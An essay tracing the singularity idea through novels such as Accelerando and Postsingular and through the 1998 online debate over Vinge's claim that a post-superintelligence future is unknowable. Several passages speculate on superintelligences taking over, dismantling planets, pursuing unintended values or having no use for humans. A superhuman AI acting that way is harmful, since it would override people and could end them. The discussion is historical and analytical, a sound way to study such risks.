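*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) follows one family through the whole transition. Its nine linked stories, first printed in *Asimov's* magazine between 2001 and 2004, are grouped into three parts called "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity". The book opens in a recognisable Amsterdam, where Manfred Macx, who gives away profitable ideas for a living, takes a telephone call from a machine intelligence that has learned English from children's television and wants to defect.

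The first creatures to live as software in Stross's book are lobsters. *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?*, an August 2004 article in *Popular Science*, traced them to a real laboratory. Researchers in San Diego had built an electronic version of 14 neurons from a spiny lobster's gut, after one of the researchers had spent 25 years working out how those neurons behave. A human brain has about a hundred billion neurons. Stross had started from a real result and gone far beyond it, which Henry Abarbanel, a physicist in the group, thought was just what a science fiction writer should do.

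Stross tracks the change by comparing the computing power of the processors that factories make each day with that of the babies born the same day. The two are nearly equal at the start of the second chapter, and by the fourth the world's processors have 10,000 times the computing power of humanity. The singularity does not arrive at a single moment, and three members of a crew, travelling as software in a starship the size of a drink can, disagree about when it happened. One says four years ago, another says 2016, and the third thinks the idea is silly.

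Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, gave *Accelerando* as an example of a "soft takeoff", a transition that lasts years and whose beginning and end people may dispute. In a "hard takeoff", such as the one in Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" (1983), the transition may take less than 100 hours. The difference matters to a novelist because in a soft takeoff the characters change along with their world, so their prediction horizon moves forward as they do, and a reader can follow them at least part of the way.

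The mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker read Stross's book in 2005. In his working journal, *Postsingular Writing Notes* (Rucker, 2007), he praised Stross for looking the singularity "in the eye" but found the later chapters weaker: "He's reaching the limits of what he can think about". He also suggested that the book wastes pages on recaps because it was made from separate stories. In the later chapters, vast minds fill the solar system and others exist far away. They either behave like humans on a larger scale or act for purposes that are never explained. Those in the solar system spend much of their time behaving like corporations, and whole civilisations fall to financial scams. The distant ones seem to be attacking the structure of space-time.

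Rucker also checked the engineering. Stross's machines take planets apart and spread them around the sun as shells of computing matter. A planet of radius R, spread evenly over a sphere of radius d, makes a shell of thickness R³/3d². For the Earth at its present distance from the sun, that is a little under four millimetres, which Rucker judged more than adequate for tiny computers. But he thought the project was pointless. He argued that ordinary matter already carries out enormously complex computations, so grinding up the planet would gain little and destroy the organisation that living things have built up. Whether or not he is right, he and Stross can use arithmetic and reasons to disagree about a world after superintelligence, which nobody can do about the prospects of ball 41.

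The disagreement produced another novel, Rucker's *Postsingular* (2007). Within the first few chapters, microscopic machines consume Mars and start on the Earth. An inventor named Ond reverses the damage, then releases a gentler kind of machine that coats every object and connects everybody to a shared network. One scene, described in io9's *Kiss My Singularity, Says Author Rudy Rucker*, comes closer than most to showing an enlarged mind. Ond is making brilliant calculations, but when he disconnects, he can't remember what he was thinking about, because the thoughts were partly in the network. Rucker conveys the scale of these thoughts by showing Ond lose them, so he doesn't have to write out the thoughts themselves.

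Doctorow and Stross treated the subject as comedy in *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), whose title comes from a standing joke about believers in the singularity. In the novel, about a billion people remain on Earth. The rest have become software in a cloud of machinery so thick that it hides the sun, and they pester their relatives below with disruptive inventions. Huw Jones, a bad-tempered Welsh potter, must serve on a jury that decides which inventions are worth adopting and which are too dangerous (Publishers Weekly, *The Rapture of the Nerds*). Stross said in an online discussion that the book was partly an argument with *Accelerando*, which he called a "non-cynical" treatment of the same idea (Newcomb, 2012, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*). The novel still needs a character like Huw, who has to live under the cloud without understanding it.

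### The quarrel among the writers

The *Popular Science* article asked whether the genre was losing sight of the future. It described a field full of elves, alternate histories and empires in the year 12,000, with only a few writers trying to imagine the next several decades. "We're staring into a fogbank," Stross said. The introduction to *Superhuman Imagination*, *Reason*'s interview with Vinge, similarly reported that many leading writers would not speculate more than 20 years ahead.

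The opaque wall that Vinge described in 1993 is one explanation for the shortage of near-future novels, but there are others. The anthropologist Judith Berman surveyed stories published in 1999 and found many of them nostalgic and wary of new technology. Writers may turn to fantasy because they dislike the future, even if they can imagine it. Vinge described a more practical difficulty to Salon (1999), saying that in the early 1960s it was easy to have ideas that would not come true for 20 or 30 years. Fast progress of any kind makes near-future novels outdated, even if no superior mind ever appears. The shortage is therefore weak evidence that the future had become unknowable.

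Other writers were bored with the singularity. Rucker complained in 2005 that it had become an article of faith, as space stations had been in the 1960s, and he suspected that widely held beliefs about the future are always wrong. But he had no patience with colleagues who insisted they couldn't write about a world so strange. He thought science fiction was for writing about such worlds, and Stross was already doing it.

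In 2010 the critic Annalee Newitz argued that visions of the singularity were not weird enough, because they assumed that technology would solve people's problems and ignored the new ones it would create. Doctorow replied on Boing Boing that this might be true of people who treated the singularity as a prediction or a social project, but not of the fiction. He said novels such as *Postsingular* and Vinge's *Rainbows End* were all about "problems lurking inside the solutions". Ond's network in *Postsingular* is an example. Gizmodo's *Postsingular Is Rudy Rucker's Wildest Ride Yet* notes that it soon fills with spam and malware.

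Doctorow's own example was the record companies, which correctly foresaw that technology would put a disc player in every room and let them sell everyone the same music again. They did not ask what would happen when the technology kept improving, and customers copied the discs and shared them online. A writer can ask what would happen next with a superintelligence without being as intelligent as it is.

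The results are less clearly about the future. Doctorow (2007), in *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights*, had called science fiction "a literature of the present", in which even a sincere attempt to depict the future carries the biases of its author's day. On that view, the spam in these novels comes from the internet of 2007, and the books are interesting for what they reveal about it. Vinge claimed more for fiction, telling *Popular Science* that a well-written story is like running a simulation under certain ground rules. A reader may later notice an event that resembles the early symptoms of "scenario Z" and immediately know some of the possibilities. The story can be useful in this way even if most of it never comes true.

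### What the stories manage to describe

None of these works shows a strongly superhuman mind thinking, so Campbell was right about that much. Vinge shows an empty planet and a trail of destruction, and Chiang shows baffled scholars. Stross and Rucker go further into the singularity, but their observers remain recognisably human, and the largest minds either act like people or act for unexplained reasons. Even Greco announces his best ideas without explaining them.

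The argument from definition needs much more support than Campbell's rule, and readers clearly did find such speculation interesting. *A Fire Upon the Deep* shared the 1993 Hugo Award, one of the field's main prizes. A defender could answer that readers also find dragons interesting, so their interest doesn't show that the speculation is sound. The better evidence against the argument is the stories' conditional reasoning, such as what parents would do if their children outgrew them, or how much of a shell could be built from one planet. Readers can check this reasoning for mistakes without knowing whether its assumptions will ever hold.

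Nearly all of these stories leave some people alive, fairly free and able to object, because readers need characters they can follow. A superintelligence would not have to leave anyone in that position, so even the well-made stories probably make human survival and freedom look more likely than they are.

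## The 1998 debate over whether the future after superintelligence is unknowable

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised an online debate, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, because conversations about the singularity usually wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. He invited 34 people to comment, including himself and I. J. Good, and thirteen did, though Good was not among them. Vinge replied to each commentary, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join in on the Extropians list, an email forum for people who wanted technology to overcome ageing and other human limits.

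Vinge noticed that the most frequent criticism in the 1998 debate was of his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He was used to people doubting that a machine could ever match the human mind, but most of these critics took superintelligence seriously and wanted to think about what would follow it.

### Whether ignorance is a reason to stop asking

An argument close to the one from definition was already circulating on the Extropians list that July. One member wrote that nobody could assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might choose to do, unless the laws of physics ruled it out. Hanson replied that the member probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, though other people could. The member reasonably answered that he could look up the black hole, or ask an expert and check the result, but there were no books or experts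 on the motives of superintelligences.

In a post of 20 July, Hanson replied that the best experts in banking already know things that bear on banking after the singularity, though this is relevant only if banks still exist then. A stronger argument was that people who know nothing about a subject may still learn something if they try, so present ignorance is no reason to refuse to inquire. He added that knowledge of the distant future grows gradually. People in 1998 knew more about the year 2098 than people in 1898 had, and he expected them to know still more in ten years. He found no point in the future at which this knowledge dropped abruptly to nothing.

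In his commentary, Bostrom considered the strict version of the unpredictability claim, which is that knowledge of the world after the singularity "cannot be had". He argued that if this were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could anticipate the results of any present action.

Suppose two laboratories are close to building a superintelligence. One has spent years on giving it humane aims, and the other has never discussed the matter. Anyone who accepts the strict claim has no grounds for hoping that the first laboratory finishes before the second. Bostrom's argument shows how much a person has to give up to hold the claim, but it doesn't refute it, since steering the outcome might be impossible. Someone who accepts the claim and is fairly content with the present could still justify trying to delay the singularity, because he would be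 exchanging a world he knows for one he doesn't.

Bostrom also objected to including unpredictability in the definition of the singularity. If superintelligence arrived, technology advanced rapidly, and people had foreseen the results quite well, they could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom thought this was a purely verbal question, but that people needed to settle it to avoid talking past one another. He also thought the definition tended to create "a mental block".

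Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on human enhancement, separated three kinds of singularity. In the "Transcension", people change into something completely different and unknowable. At the "Inflexion Point", progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. The "Wall", or "Prediction Horizon", is the date after which people can't predict or understand much of what happens. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of these ideas because it was the most overwhelming. He had seen many discussions of it end when somebody announced that nothing about the world after the singularity was predictable, much as religious believers may end a discussion by appealing to the will of God. The idea also made people feel helpless.

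This criticism is about how people used the idea, which could still be true even if people used it lazily. But some people did use it that way. Hanson complained that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for analysing what would come after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

### Whether people could understand a better mind

Hanson's main objection was to the comparison with animals, usually with goldfish, which puts all creatures in a single line, each unable to understand anything much further up. He thought the sciences of mind suggested otherwise, since theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and far more restricted ones. On this view, goldfish don't understand people because they seem unable to understand anything abstract. Once a creature can think abstractly, how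 well it understands another mind depends mainly on how much it knows about minds. He gave quantum computers as an example of how fast people can learn about strange new machines when they work at it seriously.

Two months earlier, Hanson had argued in *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998) that researchers can already use their concepts to imagine a "zoo of possible minds" and ask which of these somebody would want to build. Anyone who calls such work futile must believe that the world will start producing minds from outside the zoo before it has built many of those inside, and that the outsiders will be the important ones. This is a specific claim about the future, and it needs more support than the remark that superintelligence would be very clever. Hanson expected a "fog of possibilities" instead of a wall, so better analysis could still reveal a little more of the future.

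Damien Sullivan went further in his commentary, an essay he had first posted in November 1996 as Twirlip of Greymist, a name adapted from a character in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He proposed that all undamaged humans and all other sentient creatures can comprehend the same things. He relied on the theory of computation, in which a universal machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. People seem able to act as universal machines with pencil and paper. A superior mind would then differ from ours as a new computer differs from an old one. Sullivan considered any computer different in kind from a wristwatch, but he saw nothing to suggest that anything surpasses people in that way. In July 1998 he added that his proposal was no more presumptuous than assuming that no future programming language will be able to compute things that present ones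 can't.

In the debate, Yudkowsky argued more energetically than Vinge did that the future after superintelligence would be incomprehensible. In his first reply, he wrote that a man with no visual cortex could comprehend a picture by M. C. Escher, the artist of impossible staircases, but only intellectually, as a kind of logic problem. He thought people might understand some of a superior mind's inventions in the same way, after billions of lifetimes of work.

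*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), which began as a response to Hanson's debate, gives the fuller version of the argument. Yudkowsky described a "complexity barrier", using the example of a process whose output no machine with fewer than a quintillion (10¹⁸) internal states could produce. The human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its neurons. A person with unlimited paper and time could carry out every step of the process, but the brain has no room to represent what the process as a whole is doing. Somebody might also train a dog to push the symbols around, but the dog wouldn't understand the process either. Yudkowsky added that a clever enough mind could also write quite short programs that were too dense for people to understand.

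He was right that following the steps is different from understanding. "Given enough time" is also a demanding condition. If a computer takes a billion simple steps in one second, a person working through one step per second without sleeping would need nearly 32 years to follow them, which is too late to be useful for a forecast.

People can predict things about a process that they will never comprehend. For example, nobody can summarise a string of a million ones and zeros that has no description shorter than itself. Yet about half its digits must be ones, because the string could be written more briefly if either digit were much more common than the other. Michael Nielsen, a physicist working on quantum computing, observed in his commentary that people may also understand something and still be unable to predict it. Sullivan and Yudkowsky were arguing about comprehension, so their debate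 settles less about prediction than either of them seems to have thought.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, used insects to consider how well people might predict a superintelligence. He granted that insects probably understand nothing, but argued that a butterfly's instincts amount to a rough model of the world, in which it should find flowers and avoid large animals. This model helps it cope with people reasonably well, since some of them do want to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches do even better, often to our detriment. Finney concluded that people might predict those aspects of superintelligent behaviour that they can describe at all, without coming close to appreciating the thoughts behind it.

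This goes a little beyond the example of the dog and the suitcase, because it suggests testing a simple creature's predictions by whether they succeed at the level of detail the creature attempts. The butterfly example offers only limited comfort, though. Insects acquired their instincts by trial and error, through a great many deaths over millions of years, while people have had no such practice with superintelligence and would have to rely on reasoning. The butterfly also has no instinct about ploughs or insecticides, so a farmer who has never noticed it can do it more harm than the hand it predicts well enough.

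Hanson liked Finney's analysis but was more disturbed that people have little use for ants and usually kill them because they can't communicate with them. Ants could clear up some dust in return for a cup of syrup, but nobody can offer them the deal. Software is much stupider than ants, yet its future looks brighter because people can tell it what to do. Human beings can take instructions too, so Hanson reasoned that if superhuman minds found them useless, it would be because people couldn't do the work, or couldn't do it as cheaply as some competitor. This argument uses ordinary economics to explain what would decide whether such minds had a use for us, but it isn't reassuring, because nothing guarantees that people will be the cheapest way to get anything done.

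### What physics and computation rule out

Nielsen thought Vinge's conception of the singularity required three separate hypotheses:

- **Dominant AI:** within the next few decades, AIs will come to dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered.
- **Incomprehensibility:** if that happens, people cannot make predictions beyond that point.
- **Defeatism:** new technology will make possible anything that physics allows, so trying to predict is pointless.

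He found the first highly questionable. Very intelligent beings may not want to run everything, just as the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. They may also not compete for the same things, and humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth. Wherever the machines did not take over, human life might stay as predictable as it is now. Vinge liked the bacteria example and agreed that superintelligences might prefer to live elsewhere, perhaps on the surface of a neutron star, but he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might be stuck here with us.

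However, Vinge's argument does not really need the hypothesis of dominance, and the other two hypotheses matter more. A machine that only sold inventions could make the next few years very hard to predict, just as a new disease can.

Against the second, Nielsen argued that prediction requires only unequal probabilities, not certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain who would win, but the evidence justified giving Bill Clinton a very high probability of beating Bob Dole. Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to say that nobody could make useful predictions of this kind about a world with dominant AI. The predictions might be much less reliable than today's, but people could at least exclude some possibilities.

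He replied to the defeatists that people don't yet know what physics allows, but can find out. Einstein's 1905 theory implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, which is one reason to think that nobody ever will. In 1982 two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They needed no new experiments, because the proof uses elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. In both cases people learned about a limit on all future technology without knowing what that technology would be.

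Such limits can affect minds. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit. If superintelligences built a shell of computers around the sun at the Earth's distance, as in *Accelerando*, its opposite sides could not communicate any faster. However fast each part thought, the whole shell could not react as a single mind to anything that was over in ten minutes.

Nielsen also gave an example from computer science, which he overstated. If a circuit is made of simple logic gates and its inputs are fixed, a computer can easily work out the output by evaluating the gates one after another. In the problem called Succinct Circuit Value, the computer receives only a short description from which it could generate the circuit. If the gates have numbers 300 binary digits long, there can be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nielsen wrote that computer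 scientists had proved that no efficient method exists for this problem, "either on a classical computer, or even on a quantum computer".

The first half is correct. An efficient solution is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The time hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, shows that some problems a computer can solve in exponential time have no efficient solution on an ordinary computer, and Succinct Circuit Value is as hard as any of these. But the proof doesn't extend to quantum computers. Ordinary computers seem to need exponentially longer to imitate a quantum computer, so a quantum computer might quickly solve a problem that they can't. Most computer scientists expect that a quantum computer couldn't solve Succinct Circuit Value efficiently, but nobody has proved this, even for an ordinary computer that can toss coins as it works.

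The correction does little damage to Nielsen's case, because even a superintelligence can't overturn a valid proof. The theorem about ordinary computers is a firmer limit than the speed of light, since physicists might one day have to revise relativity. Nielsen himself doubted the relevance of these constraints, admitting that they were "arguably not so interesting". He was not sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, which are hard enough to forecast in existing societies. Knowing that nobody can clone an unknown quantum state, for example, is little help in predicting whether people will be free.

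### What the builders want, and what the machine wants

Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if there were several competing superintelligences, which he doubted, economic reasoning could be used to predict some of their behaviour. Astronomers could in principle observe the expansion he predicted if it happened elsewhere in the universe. Vinge had suggested that the universe looks empty because older civilisations are too strange to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, since even a very strange civilisation should be visible if it was rebuilding the stars. But he was assuming that a superintelligence would want more matter or energy than it could find at home. Most aims would give it a reason to want more, though an aim such as leaving the galaxy undisturbed would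 not.

Bostrom thought that people might be able to predict much more than this by looking at the builders. He argued that human beings will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence its values. It will have the technology to make the world conform to those values, and it will keep them, because intelligence alone does not make a mind rebel in favour of a worthier goal. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, except that nobody would want to build one. One could therefore predict the possible outcomes by listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value defines a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what is valued. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis" because events, once on a track towards one of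 these states, would follow it to the end.

Bostrom acknowledged that a person could know what course the future would take without being able to picture where it ends. If a machine aimed to produce as much pleasure as possible, someone who knew this would still have to calculate which arrangement of matter does that, and would have no idea what such pleasure feels like. Bostrom accepted that later minds could be as incomprehensible to us in this sense as we are to goldfish, but he denied that this prevents useful predictions about what they will do.

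Bostrom's argument is weakest on accidents. He wrote that a superintelligence would get unintended values only if somebody made a serious mistake. That is true, but his prediction depends on such mistakes being unlikely, or at least coming in only a few kinds. If there are thousands of ways to specify a value slightly wrong, there are thousands of possible futures, and studying the builders' intentions won't show which one will happen. The prediction is also less useful if the builders disagree among themselves. Still, his opponents would have to argue about how often engineers make such mistakes, which is already an argument about what will happen after the singularity.

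Yudkowsky rejected the claim that the values would last, predicting in *Singularity Analysis* that any goal people had merely imposed on an AI would eventually collapse as the machine redesigned itself. He argued that such a goal has no support except that somebody put it there, so it would not come back once it faded. Goals with reasons behind them would replace it, because "questions of morality are questions of truth" and a superintelligence would find the answers. He gave an 85 per cent chance that there was a level of intelligence beyond which this was certain, at least for AIs that humans could design. The forecast is confident for someone who was arguing that the singularity is beyond comprehension, and it is also doubtful. A mind that wants park benches can foresee that there would be fewer of them if it stopped wanting them, so it has a good reason to protect that goal while it redesigns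 everything else.

When Finney suggested that people could draw some simple conclusions about superhuman minds, Yudkowsky answered that there were only three real questions about their motives: whether they still need atoms or care about efficiency, whether they consider humans valuable, and, if so, whether they would upgrade people by force. He said everyone would die if these minds needed atoms and didn't value humans. If they valued humans but wouldn't force anything on them, people would live in a pleasant simulated world until they chose to grow up. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and said the arguments changed every month.

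He meant this as an admission of ignorance, but it can be turned into a rough estimate. Someone with no opinion on either of the first two questions, who gave each answer even odds and treated the questions as independent, would put the chance of extinction at one in four. The number is crude, and different questions would produce a different one. But it is still informative, and any good argument on either question would change it.

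In his commentary, Mitchell Porter proposed gathering all the scenarios, including those without a singularity, and listing the questions on which they differ. Each question becomes one dimension of a grid, and each empty cell is a scenario that nobody has worked out yet. Three yes-or-no questions give eight cells, and ten give 1,024. Vinge remarked that some scenario work is more powerful when it focuses on three or four cases, but as a novelist he liked the grid because almost every cell would have stories in it.

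Yudkowsky's remaining argument weakens the case for many such grids. Besides the complexity barrier, he described a "simplicity barrier". People who ask how the singularity will alter their world imagine the present world with one thing changed, because humans find it easier to alter things than to start again. A superintelligence could rebuild from nothing, so a feature of present life would survive only if there was a reason to invent it again. He expected evolution, the physics of everyday objects and game theory (the mathematics of conflict and cooperation) to stop applying, along with nearly everything else that people take for granted. He thus expected less to survive than did the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who had suggested in his commentary that game theory and the laws of physics might be the only old lessons that still applied.

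Yudkowsky's argument is an excellent warning about hidden assumptions, and it refutes Hanson's point about bankers. It is less impressive as a case for unpredictability, because he reached it by predicting which things would vanish and why. Yudkowsky was the debate's most committed defender of incomprehensibility, and in his commentary he had answered the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. But he did not say that people could know nothing. He placed the singularity's "internal processes" beyond human comprehension, but not necessarily its goals, and he thought he might even bet that its observable behaviour would follow a few simple rules.

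### Vinge's replies and Hanson's complaint

Vinge opened his replies by proposing that people might plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second claim is much milder than "unknowable", the word he had used in 1993, because it means only that people will understand future progress less well than past progress. It also doesn't directly cover whether people will survive or who will be in charge. People can know some of the effects of progress they don't understand, just as a patient can know that a drug cures a disease without knowing how it works.

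He was similarly modest about why he had liked the word "singularity". In mathematics and physics, he wrote, it suggested a place where a simple, smooth model fails and people need a more complicated description. This is a much weaker idea than an opaque wall, because it allows that what happens there can still be described.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's argument from abstract thought. He still had an intuition in favour of the strong version of his own claim, but warned that some of his reasons depended on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like. Such assumptions are hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can know what those minds would be like. Over the previous five or ten years, he had also come to find a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. In this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than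 a human being, while a vast number of unconscious processes beneath it would sift and combine information, as they already do on a smaller scale in us. Such a mind would be rather like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, which Vinge found "fairly imaginable".

Vinge also conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that would be unattainable even after the singularity. He had once suggested that any goal a human could state would then be attainable, as long as success could be measured objectively.

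Hanson had also asked Vinge to rebuke his fans. Vinge did not exactly do so, but he said he liked to speculate about superhumans, partly for fun. He added that in a soft take-off, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". He hoped for a soft take-off, in which the transition is slow, but expected an extremely fast one.

His condition is puzzling, because foresight seems to matter at least as much in a fast transition. If the change is over in a weekend, nobody will have time to think during it, so the only useful thinking will be what people did beforehand. Vinge may have assumed that nothing people did in advance would affect a fast transition. That would follow if the machine's starting point had no lasting effect on its behaviour, but he had written in 1993 that people would have some freedom to choose the starting point. Either way, Vinge did not regard speculation as idle,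 since he called it a matter of life and death.

He also gave an example of the early symptoms that a scenario can teach people to look for. In this scenario, machines never reach the human level because every attempt to build very large software systems ends in disaster. If engineers kept designing software by strictly deterministic methods, he would bet on failure. If they turned to "non-deterministic, biological approaches" for their most powerful systems, he thought the singularity was probably coming, and that within ten or fifteen years the best way to describe those systems might be in animal terms.

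Early in the open discussion, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that the word "unknowable" wasn't meant literally, though for some reason Vinge still liked it. Hanson found it hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". He then wanted Vinge to defend the more dramatic claims that had made the idea famous, but Vinge didn't. By 11 September, Hanson was saying that if Vinge wouldn't defend them, he would settle for general agreement that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky protested that Vinge was busy and that a defence by one of his supporters should count too. But Yudkowsky had also said that nobody could debate Vinge's statements until someone fleshed them out with a specific model, in a passage that Hanson quoted the same day.

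On 16 September Hanson posted a message in which Vinge repeated his two propositions and said that, apart from these, the post-human environment was "not at all specified or restricted". Vinge added that he liked to speculate about it, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. Hanson conceded with "O.K. Uncle." and wrote that he had wrongly supposed Vinge had a concept specific enough to keep a discussion focused. To Hanson, Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

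The complaint is a little harsh, since Vinge had said openly which claim he could defend and which he merely felt to be true. But Hanson had found a real difficulty. When thirteen informed people pressed Vinge, the idea's best-known author, on the strong claim, he offered an intuition and defended a weaker claim. The strong claim is what made the idea exciting, and the argument from definition depends on it.

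### The talks of 2007 and 2010

Nine years later, Vinge seemed to have forgotten the 1998 debate. On 15 February 2007 he spoke in a series of seminars on long-term thinking. In his notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he again defined the singularity as the arrival of creatures who surpass humans intellectually, after which events are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He wrote that this "almost by definition" makes long-term thinking impractical in a future with a singularity.

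This is the closest he came in these writings to the argument from definition, but his conclusion is different. He called long-term thinking impractical, which is a reason not to plan the 2090s in detail, but he did not call speculation uninteresting. His definition also doesn't establish what he says it does. He defined the singularity by the arrival of superior creatures, and the flatworm comparison in the next sentence is a separate claim that he didn't argue for. Even if events are unimaginable, Bostrom's point applies, since people can predict some things that they can't imagine experiencing.

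The rest of the talk makes the contrast between the two kinds of future look less sharp. Vinge set the singularity aside and sketched how humanity might fare without it over tens of thousands of years. In one scenario, civilisation enjoys a long golden age. In another, which he thought much more plausible, it repeatedly collapses and recovers. Although these futures contain only human minds, his constant refrain was "Who knows?" He could not say how fast people would recover from a great catastrophe, or whether they could recover fully, because humanity has had only one history to learn from. Vinge took this ignorance as a reason to plan carefully and to found settlements away from the Earth as a precaution. He didn't explain why ignorance should have the opposite effect in a future with a singularity, which he considered more likely. He even predicted in passing that space settlement would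 probably be important in that future too, "but embedded in inconceivabilities".

At a conference on applications of AI on 15 July 2010, 17 years after his essay, Vinge (2010) asked whether people knew any more about what the world would be like after the singularity. He thought the answer was "no", because "the intelligence of the top players afterwards would be beyond us." Whether people knew more about the run-up was a more tractable question, and his answer to it was "maybe 'yes'".

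He gave the familiar reason, which overlooks that a player more intelligent than us may still have aims or limits that we know. In the same talk, he described a solution that many enthusiasts liked. If people gradually made themselves smarter, the singularity might be as "transparent and navigable" to them as earlier technological revolutions. He thought a sudden jump in human intelligence would not be especially safe, but he acknowledged that the change could be gradual.

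He had previously thought that the best precedent was the rise of humankind, which "certainly had the quality of unknowability" for the animals that came before. He now thought that the Cambrian explosion, the relatively sudden appearance of many complex forms of life about half a billion years ago, might be closer to what was happening. This comparison suggests that many new kinds of mind would appear at once, and has much less to do with what anybody could know. Towards the end he argued that later minds should welcome the continued presence of ordinary humans, because disasters can happen to any being and humans are "the all-purpose backup". He was trying to work out from simple prudence what a superintelligence would have reason to do, much as Hanson had done with the ants.

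Vinge's position seems to have changed less between 1998 and 2010 than his wording did. In the 1998 debate, when critics were asking him to justify each step, he separated the claim he could defend from the one he held by intuition. In 2007 he was introducing the idea to an audience before moving on to another topic, and he stated the strong version without qualification. His "no" in 2010 is compatible with both statements, because it means that knowledge had not grown since 1993 and leaves open how much there was to begin with. He never withdrew the intuition or produced the missing argument for it, and each time he went on to speculate anyway.

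## Attention to the idea and the complaint that it is wasted, 1999 to 2026

By 2010 many others had joined Vinge in speculating about the singularity, and critics had been complaining for a decade that the subject received more attention than it deserved. Anyone who makes that complaint seriously needs some idea of how much attention the singularity has had.

### How much attention there has been

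No one seems to have counted how often the exact phrase "technological singularity" appears each year in books, scholarly papers or news reports. Bibliometric studies, which count the publications on a subject, have covered posthumanism and technological megatrends, but apparently not the singularity.

Counting uses of the word "singularity" would be nearly useless for measuring attention to the idea, because the word has other meanings. The physics blog Backreaction (2014) quotes a dictionary that gives four: the quality of being singular, a peculiarity, a singular point in mathematics, and the mathematical representation of a black hole. The dictionary doesn't include the futurists' sense. If the word became more common in some decade, the cause might be a burst of research on black holes.

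The exact phrase "technological singularity", by contrast, misses too much. According to *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019), Vinge first used it in 1988, five years after his *Omni* column. Many writers say only "the Singularity", as Kurzweil does in the title of his best-known book.

Google's Ngram Viewer, the obvious tool for such a count, charts how often a word or phrase appears in the books Google has scanned. A 2019 update added about 19 million books, according to Google's *The rise and fall and rise again of “now more than ever”*, so charts from before and after it draw on different collections.

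Discover's *Searching For the Future* comes closest to comparing the singularity with other futurist subjects. It charted the frequency of a range of scientific terms from 1900 to 2008 and found that only "transhumanism" and "human enhancement" were still rising. They made up about one word in a hundred million, while artificial intelligence had peaked at one in a hundred thousand. The article gave no figure for the singularity. If the term was about as common as those two, it was a tiny subject in print, even three years after Kurzweil's book.

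Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found more than 8,000 such paragraphs and paid three people to read each one and mark the hopes and concerns in it. The categories included the singularity both as a hope (immortality, for example) and as a concern (machines replacing or killing people), but the paper gives no total for either. It does report 231 mentions of the broader fear that people will lose control of AI, which is fewer than eight a year in a newspaper that published about 100,000 articles a year.

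The other evidence of attention is books and events. Kurzweil published the 652-page *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and *The Singularity Is Nearer* in June 2024. He and the investor Peter Thiel started the yearly Singularity Summit in 2006, according to a timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). IEET listed Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, who had all taken part in the 1998 debate, among the speakers for the fourth Summit, in New York in 2009. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, spoke at the October 2011 Summit and reported in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* that hundreds of people came. The scholarly volume *Singularity Hypotheses* appeared in 2012, and Logan and Braga later edited another collection, *AI AND THE SINGULARITY*.

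The idea had moved from an email list to conference halls and academic publishers, but its conference audiences were only a few hundred people. The available figures suggest that the subject was small until about 2015. There are no figures for the years since, when attention to AI of every kind has grown enormously. Critics who say that the singularity has had too much attention are relying on impressions. They may be right about their own circles, since a subject can be rare in books and still dominate conversation at a technology company.

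### Whether belief in the singularity discourages long-term thought

Stewart Brand co-founded the Long Now Foundation, which is building a clock meant to run for ten thousand years. Brand (1999) devoted a chapter of his book *The Clock of the Long Now* to the singularity, and reported that some enthusiasts had already agreed on a date of about 2035. The idea had also reached the defence industry by 1994, when Tom McKendree of Hughes Aircraft drew the curve on a slide for discussions about military contracting.

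Brand complained that the prospect of a singularity changes how people behave, whether or not it ever happens. They start to talk about the near future in months and the distant future in years, and they treat anything decades ahead as "not just unknown, but unknowable". They then come to see haste as a virtue and praise reckless behaviour as decisive.

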